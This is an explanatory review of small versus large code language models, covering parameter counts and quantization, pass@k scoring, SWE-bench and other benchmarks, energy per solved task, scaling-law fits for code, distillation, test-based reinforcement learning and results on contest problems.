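# Small and large language models for code: accuracy, energy, and use in edge and cyber-physical systems

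## Model size, code tasks and units of energy

A language model for code is a program that takes in text, such as a bug report or a half-written file, and produces code. Programmers use these models to write functions, repair faults and change existing software. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) uses models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion, four thousand times as many (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). The largest models need data centers, while the smallest run on a phone or on the computer inside a machine, where electricity may be scarce and a mistake in the code can make heavy equipment move unexpectedly. Whether a small model can do the work there, and how much energy it needs, depends on how one defines "small", "the work" and "energy".

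### Parameters, tokens and memory

A model's parameters are the numbers set during training, and a "4B" model has four billion of them. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. To write a program, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats, so a 200-token function takes 200 rounds.

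A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model keeps many of its parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of these blocks for each token. Model names often include both the total and active parameter counts. For example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, meaning they are used to produce any one token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active count, but the model needs enough memory for all its parameters because any expert may be selected for the next token.

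Developers commonly release each parameter as a 16-bit number. Quantization stores it in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, at the price of some rounding error. For a model of 27 billion parameters, with 8 bits to the byte, the arithmetic is

$$27 \times 10^9 \times \tfrac{16}{8} = 54 \text{ GB} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 27 \times 10^9 \times \tfrac{4}{8} = 13.5 \text{ GB}.$$

Real files are somewhat larger. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives 55.6 GB for the 16-bit release of that dense model and 16.8 GB for a 4-bit version. Part of the difference is that the "27B" model has 27.8 billion parameters, according to the model library Ollama, which accounts for the 16-bit file exactly. The 4-bit file is still about 3 GB larger than that count implies, because formats labelled "4-bit" keep some parameters at higher precision and add scaling factors. This one averages roughly 4.8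 bits per parameter.

A computer also needs memory for the text it is processing, and longer text needs more. The 4-bit file fits on a graphics card with 24 GB and leaves some memory for the text, while the 16-bit file exceeds even the 32 GB of the largest consumer card that Sood and Savelka list. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B takes up 807 GB, despite its modest number of active parameters.

### What counts as small

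Researchers have not agreed on how large a "small" language model can be. Durán, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into resource utilization of code small language models serving*, call a code model small if it has fewer than 5 billion (5B) parameters. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, apply the term to models from 1B to 34B and note that the literature offers no strict threshold. Sood and Savelka found published ranges of 0.1B to 5B, 1B to 9B and up to about 30B, and set their own limit of 3B for "tiny" models. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) sets the limit for small models at about 20B.

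Definitions of "small" differ partly because they assume different hardware. In *Less Is More* (2026), which is about a phone app, "small" typically means under 3B parameters. *How Small is Enough?* (2025), a study of program repair, counts any model that can run on a home graphics card. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. As of 2025, it counted most models below 10B as small. Defining size by hardware is sensible for a buyer, but the limit shifts whenever phones gain memory or quantization improves.

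The bands used from here on are fixed, and they go by total parameters:

| Band | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version can fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4B | up to 8 GB | up to 2 GB | phones, embedded boards, ordinary PCs |
| Above 4B, up to 40B | 8 to 80 GB | 2 to 20 GB | laptops and PCs, for the largest with a 24 or 32 GB graphics card |
| Above 40B | over 80 GB | over 20 GB | workstations with unusually large memory, servers |

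"Small model" covers the lower two bands. A 1.5B model and a 27B model both count as small, but they differ so much that every result needs an exact parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model named 30B-A3B belongs in the middle band, even though it computes with only 3 billion parameters at a time, because it does not fit on a board with 8 GB of memory, even at 4 bits.

### Scoring code by running it

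Two correct programs may have few lines in common, so comparing a model's output word by word with a reference solution is a poor test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running the code instead and counting it as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, small checks that run a function on an input and compare the result with the right answer.

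Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can yield a working program once and a broken one the next time. The measure pass@k deals with this. It is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests, and pass@1 is simply the chance that a single attempt works. Generating exactly k programs and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n for each problem, count the c that pass, and compute

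$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which they then average over all problems. The denominator counts the ways of choosing k programs from the n, and the numerator counts the choices that contain nothing but failures.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of these contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if each attempt is treated as an independent draw with a 0.3 chance of passing, which here gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

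A pass@5 of 0.92 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs works. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as assuming an oracle that already has the tests. With 100 attempts per problem, their 12B model of 2021 solved 77.5% of problems when the tests were used to choose the program, but 44.5% when they chose the program with the highest average probability under the model. Five attempts also take about five times the energy of one. Pass@1 is therefore the fairer default for comparing a small model with a large one, unless the small model's user has tests to run.

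### One function or a whole repository

HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released, consists of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A typical task is to sum the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced the other classic set, MBPP ("Mostly Basic Programming Problems"). It has 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests per task and a median reference solution of five lines. In the paper's experiments, the prompt included the three tests used to score the model's solution.

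The description of such a task gives the model everything it needs in one paragraph, which is seldom true of professional work. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The projects average 438,000 lines of code outside their tests. The average reference fix changes 33 lines in 1.7 files, and much of the difficulty lies in finding those lines. Each issue comes with tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, and with regression tests that must pass both before and after (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The model is not given either set of tests. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these issues that human reviewers screened in 2024.

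Models usually attempt repository tasks as coding agents, which run in a loop with tools to open and edit files, run tests and try again. The agent framework is the program that supplies the tools, prompts and stopping rules, so a score on a repository task reflects both the model and the framework. On a set of 100 harder tasks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) recorded medians of 33 to 166 steps per run, depending on the model, and found little relation between steps and score. This variation can greatly change how much electricity a run uses, even though it hardly affects accuracy scores.

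Tests can be too weak to catch wrong code, or so strict that they reject correct code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more test inputs to HumanEval to create HumanEval+, which exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them, including tests that were too strict.

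### Three meanings of "match"

Reports that a small model "matches" a large one can mean at least three things.

When a small model matches a large one, the large model is often older. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud announced the 27B dense model Qwen3.6 and reported that it scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 76.2% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from the series Alibaba had launched in February. This is good evidence that training methods had improved, but weaker evidence that size no longer matters, because a large model can benefit from the same improvements. The one-point lead is also smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.9 points for a score near 77% on 500 tasks, so it is safest to treat the two models as tied.

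A stronger claim is that a small model equals a current large one. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, August 2026) notes that this 27B model was one point behind GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). The index measures general ability, not just code, and a model stays current for only months. The size of the benchmark also limits what a close score can prove. In Pigott's November 2026 comparison, the best two models scored 67.3% and 63.7%, and the gap was not statistically significant even after five runs on each of 100 tasks.

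The remaining meaning is that the small model is good enough for a given job, without comparison to another model. Georgi Gerganov, who created the llama.cpp software for running models on personal computers, wrote in June 2026 that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily on his own machines for "small mundane tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* bases its case on this meaning, arguing that most of the calls an agent makes to its model are narrow and repetitive, and that a small model suffices for them.

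The position paper also presents the standard objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation. Even if that is true, the argument for small models can hold, because the larger model's extra ability adds nothing when a task has a pass mark that both models meet. The objection is stronger when better performance is always useful or when an occasional failure has serious consequences. The paper also mixes comparisons within a generation and across generations, which is harder to excuse. It says the SmolLM2 models, none above 1.7B parameters, keep up with 14B models of their own time and with 70B models from two years before.

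### Watts, joules and what the energy is for

A watt measures power, the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill, is 1,000 watt-hours, or 3.6 million joules. An embedded board that draws 30 watts for two minutes and a graphics card that draws 450 watts for eight seconds both use one watt-hour. But a machine whose power supply can spare only 40 watts could run only the board.

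Studies of "the energy of AI coding" may measure training energy, inference energy, or energy per solved task. Training energy is spent once, so the amount per use falls as the model is used more. Inference, or running the model, uses energy for every token, including those in failed attempts. The most useful figure is therefore energy per solved task, which is all the energy spent, including on failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. Al Mamun and Uddin cite an estimate that inference causes about 60% of the emissions over an AI system's life. Durán and colleagues cite company estimates that inference makes up as much as 90% of costs in production. Emissions and costs are different quantities, but both estimates suggest that inference accounts for the larger share.

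The program that the model wrote also uses energy each time it runs. This is negligible for a script that runs once, but for software that runs continuously it can exceed all the other energy used. Suppose a model spends one watt-hour writing a control routine, and the routine is so inefficient that its processor draws an extra tenth of a watt. Over a year, that adds 876 watt-hours. A larger model that spent ten watt-hours writing a routine without the extra draw would have saved energy overall within four days.

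### Three ways to deploy a model near a machine

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment. Sensors measure the surroundings, a control unit computes a response, and actuators such as motors and valves carry it out, as Lu, Isaku and colleagues (2025) describe in *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems*. In factories, the control unit is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. Lu and colleagues distinguish models that help engineers build software for these systems from models that form part of the working system. The second group should be divided further into models that write code and models that act directly.

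In the least demanding arrangement, the model runs on an engineer's PC and a person checks its code before the target machine runs it. This leaves time for review, simulation and a second attempt. If the checks catch an error, it takes the engineer time to fix. The PC can hold a model with 4 to 40 billion parameters, its power supply is rarely a constraint, and the model can be switched off once the program is finished.

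A model can also run on an edge device, a computer close to where its output is used, and write new code while the equipment is operating. For example, a robot might generate a short routine for an object it has not handled before. No engineer reviews the code before it runs, so any checks must be automatic and quick. The model shares memory and power with everything else on the device, which favors models with up to 4B parameters, and each retry uses battery power that the robot also needs to move.

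Finally, the model can issue the control commands itself. It makes each decision with a fresh computation that must finish before a deadline, so there is no program to test in advance. If a process needs a response every 100 milliseconds, a model that produces 20 tokens per second can generate only two tokens per response. The model also has to run for as long as the equipment does. At 30 watts, running continuously uses 720 watt-hours a day.

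## Training experiments on size, data and accuracy

Released models of different sizes usually also differ in the content and amount of their training text and in their later tuning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. Researchers can isolate that effect by training many models from scratch on the same kind of text, with the same architecture, and varying only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

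Researchers usually score these training runs by loss rather than by test results. The loss is the average of −ln p on code from outside the training set, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 0.25 corresponds to a typical p of about 78%, because e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78. Very small models fail nearly every test, so their test scores are uninformative, but slight improvements still show up in their loss.

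### Three parts of the loss

The usual formula goes back to the Chinchilla study that DeepMind published in 2022. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, write it as

$$L = L_\infty + (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} + (D_c/D)^{\alpha_D} .$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The size term, which contains N, is the loss from the model being too small, and the data term, which contains D, is the loss from training on too little text. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every variable name a programmer will choose. The constants N_c and D_c set how large the size and data terms are, and the exponents α_N and α_D set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Doubling N multiplies the size term by 2^(−α_N), and doubling D multiplies the data term by 2^(−α_D).

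### 420 runs in seven languages

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues fitted this formula separately for seven programming languages. For each language, they trained models of ten sizes, from 0.1B to 3.1B parameters, on six token budgets that double from 2B to 64B, making 420 runs in total. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) tabulates the fitted values. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

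| Language | α_N | α_D | L∞ | Cut in size term from doubling parameters | Cut in data term from doubling data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.221 | 1.217 | 0.566 | 14% | 57% |
| Java | 0.447 | 1.129 | 0.397 | 27% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 0.692 | 1.247 | 0.554 | 38% | 58% |
| TypeScript | 0.439 | 1.303 | 0.518 | 26% | 59% |
| C# | 0.321 | 1.350 | 0.288 | 20% | 61% |
| Go | 0.845 | 1.149 | 0.414 | 44% | 55% |
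| Rust | 0.643 | 1.297 | 0.397 | 36% | 59% |

The data exponent is larger than the size exponent in every language, and Yang and colleagues conclude that adding data improved the models more than adding parameters. For Python, doubling the parameters reduces the size term by 14%, while doubling the data reduces the data term by 57%.

By the same numbers, the benefit of adding data also shrinks quickly. Going from 2B to 64B tokens, or five doublings, cuts Python's data term by more than 98%, while going from 0.1B to 3.1B parameters cuts its size term by only 53%. If the fit holds beyond 64B tokens, more Python text would help little, and most of the remaining improvement would probably have to come from size. The headline finding therefore describes fairly short training runs. Yang and colleagues point out that leading code models train on trillions of tokens.

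They also claim that interpreted languages, especially Python, gain more from larger models and more data than compiled languages such as Rust. Their exponents do not support this. Python has the lowest α_N of the seven languages and the third-lowest α_D, while Go, a compiled language, has the highest α_N.

### One doubling worked through

A percentage cut in one term is not yet a cut in the loss, because that depends on how large the term was. For a full calculation one needs all the constants, and Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in an October paper also called *Scaling Laws for Code*, give them. They trained 117 models with 0.2B to 3.8B parameters on 2B to 128B tokens of code from public repositories, and obtained

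$$L = 534.4\,N^{-0.4853} + 76.07\,D^{-0.2983} + 0.2193 .$$

For a model with 1B parameters and 20B training tokens, this gives

$$0.0229 + 0.0643 + 0.2193 \approx 0.307 .$$

Doubling the parameters shrinks the size term from 0.0229 to 0.0164, which lowers the loss by 0.0065. Doubling the data shrinks the data term from 0.0643 to 0.0523, which lowers the loss by 0.0120. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so both doublings need about the same amount, but doubling the data lowers the loss almost twice as much. It helps more because the data term starts out larger, even though its exponent is smaller than the size exponent. Yang and colleagues found the opposite order, with the larger exponent on data.

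The advantage of adding data shrinks as the training set grows. If the same model has already seen 128B tokens, doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.0069, while doubling the parameters still lowers it by 0.0065. With more training text than that, doubling the parameters lowers the loss more.

Luo and colleagues then checked the trade-off with three larger runs, all on the same computing budget:

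| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37B | 127B | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27B | 341B | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34B | 567B | 424 | 0.2585 |

The 2.27B model beat the 6.37B model, and the 1.34B model's loss was within 0.7% of the 6.37B model's. The usual recommendation for ordinary text, about 20 training tokens per parameter, was a poor choice for code. This is the most encouraging result in these experiments for running models on modest hardware, because the smaller model uses the same training compute but needs less memory and less arithmetic for each token it generates.

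This approach requires much more training code, and the result applies to a fixed budget. At every data size Luo and colleagues tried, the loss kept falling as the models grew. They think well-known code models tend to be small because good code is scarce and users want quick completions, not because larger models stop improving.

### How far the fitted curves can be trusted

On the three larger runs, the formula with the constants above predicted losses 1.7% to 3.5% too high. For the 6.37B model, the error was 0.0089, nearly twice the 0.0048 gap between the best and worst of the three runs. A more flexible formula called Farseer, in which the effect of data depends on model size, had errors of 0.1% to 1.0%. Both formulas were fitted to the same 117 runs, but the irreducible loss L∞ is 0.2193 in the simpler formula and zero in Farseer, so it may not be a real limit on what a model can learn.

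The choice of floor also affects the exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results for six Pythia models with and without an irreducible term, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. This may partly explain why the two code studies report such different data exponents, about 1.2 and 0.3. They also used different training text and different code to measure the loss, so the exponents cannot be compared directly.

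A poor choice of runs can also cause errors. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data always grow together, and no fit can separate their effects on the loss. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the problem worsens as the exponents for size and data approach each other. In their experiments with English-text models of 5M to 77M parameters, designs in which size and data varied more independently gave better predictions of held-out runs in 97.3% of comparisons. The 420 code runs avoid this problem because their ratios range from below 1 to 640 tokens per parameter.

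The largest model in that grid still has only 3.1B parameters. A 27B model, which counts as small here, is almost nine times that size, and the effect of a few percent of error in an exponent on predictions grows with every doubling in between. The wider study by Yang and colleagues includes models up to 14B, but they say their exponents have yet to be checked at much larger scales.

### From loss to passing tests

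If a reference program is 200 tokens long, lowering the loss by 0.01 per token multiplies the probability the model assigns to that exact program by e², or about seven, so small differences in loss can matter a great deal. But many other programs would pass the same tests. A model can also predict 199 tokens well and still get a comparison operator wrong, and loss gives that operator the same weight as a closing bracket.

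Yang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 1 trillion tokens each and measured pass@1 on MultiPL-E, which translates simple Python problems into other languages. The average over five languages was 9.8% at 0.5B parameters, 17.0% at 1.5B, 21.6% at 3B and 32.5% at 7B. Given the same large amount of data, larger models scored higher, and the step from 3B to 7B brought the largest gain in percentage points. This fits the earlier calculation that, with longer training, further gains come mainly from size.

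To predict pass rates before training a large model, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17B parameters, on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. If Q is the fraction of problems solved and C the amount of training arithmetic, their formula is

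$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

with A and α fitted for each benchmark. Q stays close to zero at low compute, then climbs, and levels off toward 1. The main fit keeps training at 20 tokens per parameter, so it cannot separate the effect of size from that of data.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to runs that used less compute, then used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much. On HumanEval, the average error in pass@1 was 1.7 percentage points, or 5.1% of the measured value. On LBPP, a set of harder Python problems, it was 1.5 points, or 13.4%. These figures suggest that the test models solved around a third of HumanEval but little more than a tenth of LBPP, so an error of similar size is a larger share of the LBPP score. A formula with an extra bend had a lower relative error on LBPP (6.7%) but a higher one on HumanEval (8.3%), so neither formula was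 clearly better for code.

Predicting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy gave an average relative error above 6% across all benchmarks, against about 2% for the direct formula, because the error in the first step carries over into the second. Additional models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, performed at chance level on code, so more compute helps with programming only if the training text contains enough code.

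The number of attempts, k, enters through a second formula:

$$\log(-\log Q) = \log A + \alpha \log C + \beta \log k + \delta \log C \,\log k .$$

The final term lets the benefit of extra attempts vary between models. For HumanEval, the formula was fitted to runs with at most 32 attempts and tested on larger runs and more attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points, or 7.9%. On the formula's logarithmic scale, each extra attempt was more helpful to models trained with more compute. A weakly trained small model can raise its score by trying repeatedly, but a stronger model scores higher again if it also gets several attempts.

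### Fitting pass rates to parameters and tokens

A compute-only curve is of limited use to someone choosing between a 3B model with long training and a 12B model with short training. Krajewski and colleagues therefore also fitted −log Q to separate terms for parameters and tokens, and predicted the held-out runs with an average relative error of 6.4%. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, examined the same idea more closely, though on mathematics problems instead of code. Their version has a floor, and all its constants depend on the number of attempts:

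$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = N_0 N^{-\beta} + D_0 D^{-\gamma} + E_0 .$$

The experiments used Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters and 128 problems from each of two sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). On GSM8K, a fit that treated parameters and tokens separately described the existing models better than one based on compute alone, but it was not much better at predicting the performance of the model trained with the most compute. Forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 100 to 300 of the target model's compute.

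The floor E₀ starts at 3.87 for few attempts and falls to zero at around 300 attempts. Taken literally, a floor of 3.87 means that scaling could never raise the pass rate above e^(−3.87), about 2%. Models of similar size with better training have since solved most of GSM8K. The fitted ceiling applied only to one family of models and one training set, and the pass-rate curves for code are probably just as specific to the models and data used to fit them.

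### Changing the text at a fixed size

All the fits above assume a fixed training recipe, but developers of small models put much of their effort into changing it. The simplest change is to the training text. Public repositories contain a lot of repetition, so developers can filter out near-copies and poor code, or have a larger model write clean exercises with solutions. Microsoft's phi-1, a 1.3B model from 2023, made this approach famous by solving about half of the HumanEval problems after training on filtered code and synthetic textbooks.

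Yang and colleagues tested the effect of text arrangement by training pairs of models on the same 1 trillion tokens. One model in each pair saw the programs in random order, while the other saw each program directly followed by its translation into another language. Placing translations together raised the average pass@1 from 21.6% to 25.1% at 3B parameters and from 32.5% to 33.8% at 7B. The 3B model trained this way still scored well below the 7B model trained on randomly ordered programs. The effect also varied widely by language. At 7B, Java rose from 14.6% to 32.3%, while Python fell from 34.2% to 26.2%.

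In 234 additional runs, Luo and colleagues found that mixing ordinary prose into the training data helped code models when computing budgets were low but hurt them when budgets were high.

The survey reports an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a dense model from 2024, on 75,000 synthetic exercises. Three passes over the exercises raised its HumanEval score from 63.4% to 85.4%, but its MBPP score only from 83.9% to 86.2%. The uneven gain suggests that the model partly learned the form of answer that HumanEval requires. The survey also does not make clear whether the starting point was the base model or an instruction-tuned version. The same data initially made Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) much worse. After one pass, its HumanEval score had fallen from 78.7% to 22.6% and its MBPP score from 79.9% to 9.8%. Its HumanEval score was back above the starting level after three passes, but its MBPP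 score was still 45.5% after five and recovered, to 83.6%, only after ten.

The survey also compared datasets, using 50,000 examples from each. Datasets with runnable code or tests gave the most reliable improvements, and chat-style examples without them did poorly on the stricter version of MBPP. The survey concludes that quality matters more than volume, but this comparison cannot establish this because it used the same number of examples from each dataset.

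### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Ordinary training text shows only the one token that a programmer happened to write. A teacher can supply its whole probability distribution, including which alternatives are nearly as good. The student then minimizes

$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

at each position, where v runs over all possible tokens and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The sum is zero when the two agree completely. A cheaper method is to let the teacher write out solutions and train the student on them as ordinary text. The exercises in the 14B experiment above were of this kind, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written them.

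DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning at a fixed model size in its January 2025 report on R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671B parameters. Both methods started from the same 32B Qwen base model. Training on R1's written solutions gave a pass@1 of 57.2% on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, while large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher gave 40.2%. The comparison excludes the compute used to train R1, but once a strong teacher exists, training a 32B model on its solutions can be far more effective than reinforcement learning alone.

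### Rewards from tests

Reinforcement learning needs no reference solution, only tests. The model writes a group of programs for each problem, a separate program runs them in isolation, and each one that passes earns a reward of 1. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average programs more likely and those of worse ones less likely. In one common method, the score of program i in a group of n is its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

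$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

If 4 of 16 programs pass, each passing program scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and each failing one scores 0 − 4/15, or about −0.27. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This puts weak models at a disadvantage, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts gets at least one success in only 15% of groups of 16. The training problems therefore have to be easy enough for the model being trained.

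Details of the method also affect accuracy. In the survey's experiments, the best pass@1 on LiveCodeBench ranged from 27.4% to 32.2% depending on how the scores were calculated. Raising the limit on answer length from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens increased the best pass@1 from 30.7% to 33.6%, but varying the number of programs per problem from 4 to 64 made almost no difference.

In 2025, the Agentica project and Together AI further trained a 14B model on about 24,000 problems with tests. Its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6% with no added parameters. DeepSeek had produced the starting model by distillation, training it on solutions from the 671B R1.

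## Benchmarks on short programming tasks

Distillation and reinforcement learning can raise a model's score considerably without adding parameters, so a small model trained with them may do better than its size suggests. Most tests of this use self-contained tasks: writing a function, fixing a one-line bug, describing a piece of code in a sentence, or deciding whether two programs do the same thing. On each task, researchers have reported small models that match larger ones or score so well that a larger one seems unnecessary.

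### Writing functions

Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, tested 20 open models with 0.4B to 10B parameters, released between 2022 and 2024, on three sets of Python problems: HumanEval, MBPP and Mercury. They included no larger model, so their results show how accuracy changes with size among small models, but not whether small models match large ones. These are the pass@1 scores and graphics-card memory for six of the 20:

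| Model | Released | HumanEval | MBPP | Mercury | Mean | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 2024 | 44% | 51% | 66% | 54% | 6.6 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 2024 | 51% | 57% | 68% | 59% | 10.8 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 2024 | 62% | 63% | 70% | 65% | 23.7 GB |
| OpenCodeInterpreter 1.3B | 2024 | 59% | 44% | 56% | 53% | 12.0 GB |
| OpenCodeInterpreter 6.7B | 2024 | 73% | 59% | 70% | 67% | 23.3 GB |
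| InCoder 6.7B | 2022 | 15% | 15% | 1% | 10% | 23.5 GB |

Within each family, the larger model is more accurate. Across families, training matters at least as much as size, since the 1.5B Qwen model far outscored a 6.7B model from two years earlier. The smallest group of models averaged 35%, those between 1.5B and 3B averaged 32%, and those above 3B averaged 49%.

Hasan and colleagues estimate that a 10% gain in performance can require nearly four times the memory. They cite the step from the 1.5B to the 7B Qwen model, which raised pass@1 by 11 points (a fifth of the smaller model's score) and memory use 3.6-fold. The absolute memory figures are less informative because six of the eight models above 3B used 23.3 to 23.7 GB on 24 GB cards, probably filling whatever memory was available while generating programs in batches of up to ten. But the ratio is close to that for the parameters alone,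 which *How Small is Enough?* puts at 3.3 GB for the 1.5B model and 13.6 GB for the 7B model at 16 bits.

The study also compared four programming languages. Median pass@1 was 25% in Java, 23% in Python and JavaScript, and 16% in C++. An analysis of variance found no significant difference (p = 0.46), which Hasan and colleagues took as a sign that small models generalize across languages. The test was too weak to support that conclusion because it treated the four sets of scores as coming from unrelated models, although the same 20 models produced all of them. The wide spread between good and bad models can then easily hide a real difference between languages. Ruling out a weakness in C++, a common language for embedded software, would require comparing each model's own scores across languages.

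### Newer and harder problems

By 2026, HumanEval and MBPP no longer separated good models well. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, ran five models on the stricter versions of both sets and on the 175 contest problems that were new in the sixth release of LiveCodeBench. They switched off the newer models' option of reasoning at length before answering. Given only the task description, the models passed at these rates:

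| Model | Released | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 2023 | 72.8% | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 2024 | 82.8% | 66.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 82.8% | 66.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 91.5% | 72.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 89.6% | 70.9% | 53.1% |

The 7B model from 2024 trailed Qwen3.6-27B by 9 points on HumanEval+ and 6 on MBPP+, but by 33 on the contest problems. The two older sets are close to saturated. Good models already solve nearly every solvable task in them, so even a much better model can gain only a few points. On MBPP+, the highest achievable score is well below 100%, partly because some task descriptions are too vague. Adding up to three worked examples to the prompt raised every model's MBPP+ score by 7 to 10 points, but made no clear difference on the contest problems. Energy studies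 that measure accuracy on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as Al Mamun and Uddin do for 11 models, also understate how much models differ on harder problems.

The 7B and 9B models score almost the same on the two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Saturation cannot explain this, because the 27B models score higher. The 7B model specializes in code, and both benchmarks had been public for three years when it was released, so its training text may have contained the problems themselves or many similar exercises. The contest problems date from early 2025, after the 7B model's release but before that of the three 2026 models, so leakage may also have inflated the newer models' 33-point lead.

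Liang and colleagues also found that the larger models were much better at inferring a rule from examples, a skill that pass rates barely measure. They wrote vague instructions such as "Remove duplicates from a list", which a program can satisfy by keeping the original order or by sorting. Each model received each instruction twice, with the same example inputs but with outputs that followed a different rule each time. It succeeded only if both of its programs followed the rule shown when run on new inputs. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded in 11% of cases, the 9B model in 24%, and the two 27B models in 61% and 66%. When the instruction stated the rule in words, the 27B models got every case right, so they could write the programs but often failed to infer the rule from examples. The models differ in training as well as size, but small models will probably often miss the intended rule when it is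 specified mainly through example tests.

### A 3B model on contest problems

A small model can close much of the gap on contest problems by reasoning at length. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 3B base model of the 2024 Qwen2.5-Coder family on worked solutions from stronger models and then with reinforcement learning, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per problem. The resulting model scored 80.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 83.6% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, released in February 2026, and 62.0% for the 4B model of the same series. An earlier 1.5B version (*Tiny Model, Big Logic*, 2025) had reached 51.1%.

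Xu and colleagues then used 32 problems from contests that the programming site LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, with four attempts at each. VibeThinker-3B passed on 123 of 128 attempts, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 115, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on all 128. The contests ended two weeks before the report appeared, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the solutions. But 32 problems is a small sample, and repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. Four of VibeThinker's five failures came in a single contest, in which the 397B model also failed four times, possibly because neither could solve one of the problems. The eight-attempt difference between these two models is therefore best treated as a tie. The larger models may also have run under different settings, because their results came from a public leaderboard.

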